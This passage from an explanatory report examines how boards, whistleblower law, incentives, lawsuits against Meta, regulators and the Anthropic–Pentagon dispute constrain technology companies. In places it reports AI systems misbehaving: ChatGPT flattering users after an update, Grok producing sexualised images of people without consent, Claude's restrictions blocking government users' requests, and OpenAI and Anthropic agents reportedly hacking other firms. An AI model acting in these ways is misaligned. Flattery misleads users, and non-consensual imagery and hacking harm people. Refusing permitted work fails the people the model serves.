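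They also have to use their power. One of the four board seats that the trust had filled became vacant in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in early October. That left the trust's choices with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had the deciding vote in a tie. So the trust had the formal right to choose a majority of the board, but its directors did not hold a majority in practice.

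Anthropic's seven founders own a company that holds another special share. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share has no end date, but Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share disappears once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes only on limited matters. Because executives need employees' agreement to change the arrangement, the trust is better protected than an ordinary company policy. The protection is weaker against a decision that most people at the company want, especially since many employees own shares and could lose money if the trust held back an important product.

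### When a company takes authority back

The main objection to stronger internal governance is that a company can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Google ended its outside council after nine days, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Executives have the strongest reason to remove a veto when it blocks a valuable product, which is also when the veto matters most.

Defenders of internal governance can reply that some promises are harder to withdraw than others. Executives can usually rewrite an internal policy whenever they like, but changing a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, takes a formal vote and a filing with the state. Before Anthropic's share sale, for example, nobody could use the certificate to turn the trust's special share into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. A contract with someone outside the company gives that person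 a right to object, and a written agreement with an attorney general may give the state grounds to go to court.

Such terms help only if somebody can and will enforce them. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh its public purpose, but people harmed by its products can't sue on that basis. Secrecy also makes enforcement harder. In October 2026, loops noted that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public, so outsiders could not check how the trust might end.

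OpenAI's board found in 2023 that legal power can also be hard to use. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The board had kept its legal powers throughout, but it could not run the company without its staff.

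Such a board could still be useful. It might find it easier to delay one model than to dismiss a popular chief executive, since fewer employees would threaten to leave over a delay. Its position would also be stronger if it had explained its standards to staff beforehand and could show how the model fell short of them. But the employees who have to accept the decision often own shares in the company, and they can leave regardless of what the board's charter says.

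### Protecting employees who object

An ethics team can lose its authority while its members keep their legal rights as employees. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief based on interviews, recommends that companies and governments strengthen protection for whistleblowers. A legal right to object could make ethics staff less afraid of being fired without giving them any control over a product.

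California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and keep them informed about what happens to their reports.

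SB 53 leaves out many of the people and harms that ethics teams deal with. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A researcher who found that a hiring tool rejected qualified women would need to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't list independent evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures, so it is unclear whether it would help someone like Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with the evaluator METR.

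The law took effect in January 2026, so it has little track record. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports under the law. The number of reports will be hard to interpret, since a low figure could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are still afraid to report. It would be more useful to know how many reports led a company to change something, and whether the employees who made them kept their jobs.

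A union lets employees object together, which makes it harder for a company to single out one critic. Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, partly to gain a say in ethical questions. But it represented a small minority of the workforce, and Google had no duty to negotiate with it. In the United States, even a recognised union can generally require a company to bargain only over pay, hours and working conditions, not over what it sells. Google employees had their best-known success in 2018, without a union, when their protests led the company to let its Project Maven contract expire.

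German works councils have firmer rights. Employees elect them, and an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council's right to be asked for agreement comes from a statute, so an employer can't withdraw it.

However, the right protects employees, not the users of the employer's products, and it has limits even at work. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used it through private accounts that the employer could not monitor, so the court found that the council's right over monitoring did not apply.

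## Can pay, customers and lawsuits make companies act on warnings?

A company that can overrule its ethics team may still follow the team's advice if ignoring it costs enough. In a made-up example, suppose the team finds a harmful feature and proposes a change to reduce the harm, which would cost the product team $4 million in work and lost revenue. If the company ignores the warning, it has a 10% chance (p) of paying a $100 million penalty (L). A company that considers only money makes the change if it costs less than the expected penalty, p × L. Here the expected penalty is $10 million, so the company makes the change.

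If the penalty were $20 million, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the company would save money by ignoring the warning. Slow courts can have the same effect. If the $100 million falls due in ten years and the company can earn 10% a year on its money, the expected loss is worth about $3.9 million today, slightly less than the cost of the mitigation.

A manager may also refuse a change that would benefit the company. Suppose the manager expects to move on in two years, and the chance of a penalty before then is 1%. Acting on the warning is certain to reduce the manager's results by $4 million, while ignoring it would reduce them by only $1 million on average.

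American courts make a similar comparison when deciding negligence cases. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the harm. Hand counted the harm to everyone, while a company making this calculation for itself counts only what it expects to pay. A feature could do $500 million of harm to users and never cost the company more than $20 million.

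Real companies can't estimate p this precisely, and many managers would refuse to hurt people even if doing so were profitable. But legal risk was the most persuasive argument that the ethics staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had, so expected penalties seem to influence decisions.

### Bonuses and shared targets

A company can make managers care about later harm by changing how it judges their performance. It might give the ethics team and the product team the same targets, such as 3% more daily users and 10% fewer reports of abuse. A launch that increased both daily users and abuse reports would count as a failure for the product team, and the ethics team would have a reason to look for ways to reduce abuse without slowing growth.

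A company could also give people credit for sensibly cancelling launches. X, a research laboratory owned by Google's parent company, has paid bonuses to teams that ended their own projects. X wanted to stop spending money on ideas that would not work, but the same reward could protect a product manager who drops a feature because of a warning.

There is little evidence that such incentives change products. In 2019 Facebook began to base employees' bonuses partly on the company's progress on major social issues. The next year its staff still chose the version of a feed change that kept people opening the app. The bonus depended on the whole company's progress, so a single team probably had little to lose by protecting its own metric.

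Microsoft tied executives' pay to security in 2024, after a US government review blamed the company's poor security culture for a breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email. For the following financial year, one third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus depended on security work. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

The sums at stake for executives were modest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year of the review and received about $5 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose to $79 million, most of it in shares. An executive paid mainly in shares gains from better security only as far as investors notice it. In July 2025 hackers broke into many organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that the company's first patch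 had not fully fixed. One attack doesn't show that the new incentives failed, since there might have been more attacks without them.

Safety bonuses can also pay out in a disastrous year. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. Transocean, which owned the rig, paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its company-wide incident measures had improved. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. If a technology company tied bonuses to a drop in abuse reports, executives could earn them by making the report button harder to find, even if abuse didn't fall.

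### Buyers and insurers

Customers can punish a company faster than a court can, but the people a product harms are often not the ones who pay for it. Advertisers pay for Facebook, and in July 2020 more than 1,000 of them stopped buying ads there to protest against hate speech. As the boycott grew, Facebook agreed to label posts that broke its rules but that it left up because it considered them newsworthy. Its revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because most of its millions of advertisers were small businesses that kept buying ads.

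An ethics team can more easily win support for helping a neglected group of users if the company wants their business. Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which designers won support for more usable products by describing underserved people as an untapped market. This argument is weaker when the group is small or poor.

Governments buy enough technology to set conditions for suppliers. Since 2001 US federal agencies have had to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, with some exceptions, so suppliers routinely fill in a standard report on how accessible their products are. The rule probably improved some products, but many agencies did not check what they were getting. A 2023 government-wide review found that the majority of agencies' most-viewed pages and documents did not fully meet the accessibility requirements. A government may also want fewer restrictions,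 as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI.

Insurance could correct two of the problems in the invented example. If an insurer charges careless companies more, they pay this year for the risk of a lawsuit ten years away, and the expense falls even on managers who will leave before then. Something similar happened in computer security after heavy losses from ransomware. Around 2021, insurers began refusing to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password, and many companies added a second check.

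Insurers find AI harder to price because they have few past losses to learn from. In late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from some business policies. An exclusion leaves the company to pay for its own mistakes, which may make it more careful. But it also removes an outsider with a reason to inspect the product. Liability policies also generally don't cover harm that a company expected or intended. There seems to be no public case of an insurer making an AI company change a consumer product.

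### The lawsuits over Meta and young users

Thousands of people, school districts and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, alleging that the companies designed their apps to make children use them compulsively. The companies deny this. Courts have tried or scheduled a few representative cases first, so that both sides can judge what the others are worth. *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, lists the main results.

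| Case | Stage reached in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict in March; Meta has appealed | $6 million in damages |
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | Jury verdict in March and judge's order in August; Meta says it will appeal | $375 million and $567 million, plus changes to the apps in New Mexico |
| New Mexico against Meta, privacy | Jury verdict in September and penalty in October; Meta says it will appeal | $25 billion |
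| Nearly every state and territory against Meta | Settlements in August | Up to about $18 billion, plus changes to the apps |

The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). Meta takes in that much revenue about every 15 minutes. But if 3,000 other plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $18 billion, so even a small verdict can give a company a reason to change.

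Most of the later test cases did not reach a verdict. The next two teenagers either settled or dropped their claims, and in October Meta settled with two more shortly before or during jury selection. The first school district given a trial date settled with all four companies in May. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) pointed out that the companies had chosen that case to go first. The next district's trial is due in January 2027. A settlement doesn't establish that an app hurt anyone, because a company may pay to avoid a long trial it might have won.

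In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, a judge ordered the company to change its product. The jury had found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about their sexual exploitation on its apps. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge compared the harm to pollution from a factory. He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered Meta to display warnings, restrict its AI chatbots, hide like counts on minors' accounts by default, and stop adults from messaging minors they are not connected to.

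The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or personalised recommendations. Rivals use them too, and he reasoned that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. These features were central to the claim that the apps are addictive, so a court that deals with one company at a time may leave the designs that matter most in place. But Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology, said it was unclear which features did the most damage and that the combination probably mattered more than any single feature. The order applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline.

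New Mexico's privacy case over Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook data for the 2016 election is a better example of slow courts. The state sued in 2021 and won its judgment against Meta in October 2026. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the jury counted 43,899,720 violations. At up to $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was $219 billion before the judge reduced it. The amount owed grows by 15% a year until Meta pays. The increase makes a long appeal expensive if Meta loses, but it doesn't make up for the years before the judgment.

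New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price fell. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the shares were 2% higher after the announcement. Investors may have feared a larger penalty or expected an appeal court to reduce this one, so the rise doesn't show that they thought $25 billion was trivial.

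### What Meta agreed to change

State attorneys general began investigating Meta in 2021, and many sued in 2023. Meta settled eight days after the trial began in August 2026, without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The judge approved the main deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

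The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and an announcement by Meta (2026) list the changes. For users under 18 in the participating states, Meta agreed to:

- limit use to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit
- block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default
- mute most notifications overnight and during school hours
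- hide like counts, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up
- offer a feed without personalised recommendations and a way to turn off autoplay
- do more to identify teenagers and to remove children under 13.

The daily limit restricts the time users spend, which product teams usually try to increase. Meta also can't drop these terms on its own, as Google and Anthropic did with their promises, because a court can enforce them. But the daily limit and the night-time block last only five years unless rivals accept similar rules, and neither applies to direct messages. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University says that making the alternative feed optional was a missed opportunity, since few users change their settings.

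Meta must also respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content. This is easy to check, but Meta could meet the requirement with quick, useless replies. An independent auditor will test compliance every year for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can see internal documents and raw data, and that Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents may never learn whether the changes worked.

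Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) calls the deal a 1% tax. Meta would pay the $18 billion over ten years, or $1.8 billion a year, which is a little under 1% of its current revenue. Jackson puts the total at about three months' profit. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions, so Meta may have avoided a much larger loss by settling. These comparisons leave out what Meta would lose if teenagers spent less time on its apps, which could matter more than the payment.

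About $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* quotes a law professor who said this gave Meta and the states a shared interest in pressing the other companies. Meta says teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. That claim is convenient for Meta, but such movement is a real weakness of a penalty that falls on one company.

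The lawsuits probably led to much of what Meta agreed to, given the timing. Their role in its earlier changes is less clear. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, the year after the states sued, but parents and legislators were also pressuring it by then.

State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in 2026 over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Their claims are still allegations, and no court has ordered OpenAI to change the product as a result. If the cases reach trial, both sides will argue about what the company knew and when. The states could quote OpenAI's own account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, in which the company admitted launching it despite its testers' doubts.

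### A reason not to look

When a study shows a company how its product hurts people, plaintiffs can later use it to convince a jury that the company knew about the harm. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that Meta settled with the states partly because more damaging internal evidence might have become public.

Another invented example shows why a company might do less research as a result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its product causes serious harm. If the harm is real and nobody studies it, the company has a 10% chance of paying a $100 million penalty, so skipping the study costs $5 million on average. A study costs $1 million and would certainly find any harm, but the study's records of that harm would raise the chance of a penalty to 30% unless the company fixed the product.

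If the fix costs $4 million, the study is worth doing, because the company spends $1 million on the study and has a 50% chance of spending $4 million on the fix, for an average of $3 million. If the fix costs $40 million, the company would rather risk the penalty, which costs it $30 million on average once the documents exist. Its expected cost with the study is then $16 million, which is $1 million plus a 50% chance of $30 million, so it does better to skip the study. Liability can therefore encourage companies to study harms that are cheap to fix and discourage them from studying harms that come from the way a product makes money.

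In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had suppressed research, mainly on its virtual reality products. Two of them testified to the US Senate. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused Meta of manipulating research to hide dangers. Savage (2025), who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that this work had convinced her that Meta did not want to listen to its users.

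According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the six said that Meta had its lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies after Congress began to scrutinise the company in 2021. They alleged that the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability". *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (a letter published by the Office of Senator Blackburn) describes an internal "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

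Meta denied the allegations. It said that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. That number makes a general ban on such research unlikely, and Meta said there had never been one. But it doesn't show which questions the lawyers removed or what happened to the results. Meta also had legitimate reasons for some legal review, because US law restricts collecting data from children under 13. An outsider would need to compare the researchers' original plans with the approved versions to tell whether the lawyers were being cautious or hiding problems.

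Lawyers can affect what a court sees as well as what researchers study. In the United States, attorney-client privilege usually lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so the company has a reason to route awkward findings through its lawyers. Law360 reported that the judge in the states' case raised concerns about how Meta was handling this privilege.

Employees may also keep findings from executives. In court, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, faced questions about his staff's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety. He called this "news to me" (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If that is accurate, some warnings never reached the person best placed to act on them.

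One proposed remedy is a legal duty to study likely harms and disclose the results. American manufacturers already have to tell a federal agency when they learn that a consumer product may be dangerously defective, but a duty to investigate would go further. In the invented example, suppose a court treated the failure to do a study as a fault, raising the chance of a penalty from 10% to 40%. Not looking would then cost the company $20 million on average, compared with $16 million for doing the study, so it would do the study. It would still not make the $40 million fix, because the penalty would cost it only $30 million on average. The public and regulators would learn the facts, but the fix would save the company money only if the penalty exceeded about $133 million.

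Another proposal is to keep safety research out of lawsuits. A 2005 US law does this for some reports that hospitals prepare to learn from medical errors. Staff can be more candid when a report can't be used against their employer, but injured people lose evidence they may not be able to get elsewhere. Federal courts already use a compromise for repairs. Plaintiffs generally can't cite a later fix as proof of negligence, but the study that led to the fix usually isn't protected.

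Research by outsiders avoids part of the problem, because a company can't stop a study it doesn't control. Under its settlement with the states, Meta will share consenting users' data with an independent foundation that studies teenagers' wellbeing. Users who consent may differ from those who refuse, and the data won't reveal dangers in products Meta hasn't yet released.

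## What can law and public oversight do that an ethics team cannot?

A legislature can set limits before a product exists and apply them to every company that might make one, while a lawsuit usually starts after people have been hurt and binds only the companies that lose or settle. Some people would want this democratic oversight even if every ethics team had a veto and used it well.

### The argument from legitimacy

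Suppose a company's ethicists must decide how freely a chatbot may talk to 15-year-olds about sex. A strict rule protects some of them from exploitation but keeps others from information they need. Parents, doctors and teenagers disagree about how strict the rule should be. Training in ethics helps the ethicists see what is at stake, but it doesn't give them the right to decide for everyone else. People often accept a law they dislike because they had a vote and may win next time, but the chatbot's users did not choose the company's ethicists and can't remove them.

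According to the argument from legitimacy, people who answer to the public should make the decisions that affect millions, even if a company's ethicists would decide more wisely. Green similarly argues that in the dispute over technology ethics, almost everyone agrees that companies should behave ethically, and the real conflict is over what that requires and who gets to define it.

The argument for public oversight is stronger where people can't easily avoid a product. A borrower doesn't choose the bank's software, a passer-by doesn't choose the camera on a police officer's chest, and a teenager whose friends all use one app gives up a good deal by leaving it. Newspaper readers, by contrast, can buy another paper, and few people want a government to check newspapers' pages, even though editors' choices also affect millions of readers. A legislature can forbid a few things, require others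 and leave the rest to companies, without having to approve each launch.

Legislatures act more slowly than an ethics team, which can object to a design the week it sees it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers later added some, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

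Regulators also know less about a product than the people who build it, so they may write rules that miss the harm or forbid something useful. But a regulator with legal powers can demand the information it needs. Ethics staff often can't, even from their own colleagues, and one team had to scrape data from its own company's product.

A harder objection is that the government may itself want fewer limits than the company does. In 2026 that happened to Anthropic.

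### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Neither side disputes most of the facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

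On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or use a defence production law to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

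The argument from legitimacy seems to favour the Pentagon. Americans elected Trump, who chose Hegseth, and nobody elected Amodei. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". In September, a majority of the federal appeals court in Washington went further, writing that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

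In August, though, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had ruled that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere but had broken the law by punishing the supplier that refused. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures. Right after announcing the ban, the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic and had told it "we are very close here". Lin did not think officials who really feared sabotage would have done that.

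The appeals court ruled on a parallel measure under a different law and reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly restricted model could shut down during an operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's ruling mentions one such problem, at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. The two limits in dispute, by contrast, existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude.

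The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (Whitford, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

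The dispute shows one weakness in the argument from legitimacy: "the government" contains several bodies that can disagree. Congress had never set clear limits on either use, so the officials who wanted the freedom to use Claude in these ways were also the ones deciding whether they should have it. Voters can hold officials to account only for actions they know about, and armed forces keep much of their work secret. By refusing publicly, Anthropic at least let people know that there was a decision to make.

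Relying on companies to set these limits would still be unwise. Hegseth said none of the other suppliers had raised such concerns. Anthropic could also drop its two limits at any time. If the public wants a person to make every decision to kill, Congress could require it by law, which would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Few technology companies have visibly lost so much money over an ethical limit, although a company known for its caution might also have lost staff and customers by giving in. Its experience may discourage other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment when they refuse the Pentagon's demands. If that is right, ethics teams at companies that sell to the government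 now have another powerful reason to keep their objections quiet.

### Two rules that changed products

In September 2021 Britain's privacy regulator began to enforce the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code. The code sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. For example, a service must give children a high level of privacy by default and must not nudge them into handing over more data than it needs.

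Steve Wood examined the effects of this and other new rules in a 2024 study for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre at the London School of Economics. He counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021, more than in any other year.

Some of the changes worked against growth metrics. In the two months before enforcement began, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night, and Instagram started giving new users under 16 private accounts. These companies made the changes in many countries, so a British rule protected children whose parents had no vote in Britain. (A firm believer in the argument from legitimacy might object to that, too.)

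Wood could count only the changes that companies announced, and the total gives a minor new setting as much weight as turning off autoplay. The study also doesn't measure whether children were better off. American senators were pressing the companies about children in 2021 too, so the code can't explain everything that changed that year. Wood had worked for the regulator when it wrote the code, and the research centre is a joint venture with 5Rights, a charity that campaigned for the code. Still, several companies changed the settings the code covered just before the regulator could act against them, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

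Regulators moved much faster over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) began asking Grok to undress women and sometimes children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. CNN reported that Musk had earlier been unhappy about excessive limits on Grok, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal.

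X first responded on 9 January 2026 by restricting Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Two days later, as California's attorney general announced another investigation, X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers.

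Far fewer such pictures appeared on X, but the harm had not ended. Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and often told it that the person in the picture had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. X seems to have fixed what the public and regulators could see most easily, but left much of the same ability in the chatbot, where it was less visible.

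The regulators' influence is hard to separate from that of the victims, the newspapers and the two governments that blocked the product. But after more than a week of public anger, X merely put the tools behind a paywall. It took the stronger step only after Ofcom had opened a case that could end in a large fine, which no ethics team could have threatened.

### Complying on paper

Companies can also obey a rule without changing much. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define exactly what an employer had to do. In a 1992 article that drew on a survey of 346 organisations, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies. These showed respect for the law but left managers free to make many decisions as they had before.

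Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 for a study published in 2011. They found that judges had become more likely to treat the offices and policies as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, without asking whether they worked. In effect, employers had helped decide what the law required of them. Edelman called the employers' behaviour symbolic compliance.

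A law that requires technology companies to assess the risks of their products could also leave those products unchanged. A company might write a long assessment, the regulator might check that it exists, and a court might later accept it as proof of care. Waldman described something close to this among privacy staff. But the results of Kalev and colleagues on diversity committees suggest that an office that starts as a symbol can still have an effect.

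In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the conditions under which companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They looked at American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves in return for lighter penalties, and the researchers checked which of them followed through.

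Sites were more likely to keep the promise when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. This suggests that some managers were sincere, and that heavy threats may replace a wish to do right with a wish to avoid trouble. Sites with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

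The study was not an experiment, and an inspector can measure smoke more easily than the effect of a news feed. Still, the finding challenges both sides of the argument about ethics-washing. Voluntary promises did some good, contrary to what the harshest critics would expect, but they did the most good where the government was already watching and the least among the companies that most needed to improve.

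### Where oversight stands

The European Union has written the strongest powers into law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that make them. It may soon have its first serious case. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face and three other firms. On 6 December the Commission was still studying the two companies' answers. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

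Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. Some argue that its research exemption protects a company that is only testing a model. Regulators must stay within the text of a law, often written years earlier, while an ethics team can examine anything its employer lets it see.

The United States has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

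| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company is complying |

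The list fits the pattern Edelman described, because a company could meet every deadline by hiring people, publishing a plan and holding a meeting, without changing its models. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. OpenAI and Anthropic had safety teams long before the accord, and their agents still escaped.

The accord could become more useful later. An auditor's findings might give Congress the facts it needs to write a sensible law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the companies' willingness to sign voluntarily is a mildly good sign. But the accord lacks an inspector. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies do the same for their financial audits, but there the law also specifies what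 the auditor must check and punishes those who lie.

A safety team can ask its own company to slow down, but it has no answer when executives reply that their rivals won't. A government can restrain the domestic rivals too, and can negotiate over foreign ones. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. The signatories are self-selected, and their letter is not evidence that a government would do the job well, but it suggests that some people who understand the technology want public control of it.

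### Asking the public

A legislature represents people only roughly, and few voters choose a candidate for their views on chatbots. Companies have sometimes asked the public directly.

From 2009 Facebook let its users vote on some changes to its rules, and promised to follow the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed to abolish the voting system, along with other changes. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them objected. The threshold was about 300 million, so Facebook treated the vote as advisory and abolished the system anyway. With so little publicity, a vote was very unlikely to draw 30% of a billion users, so the promise had given them almost no power from the start.

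Meta's later community forums dealt better with turnout. The company worked with researchers at Stanford University, who recruited samples of ordinary people, gave them balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and surveyed them before and after. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries took part in a 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality. A 2023 forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be.

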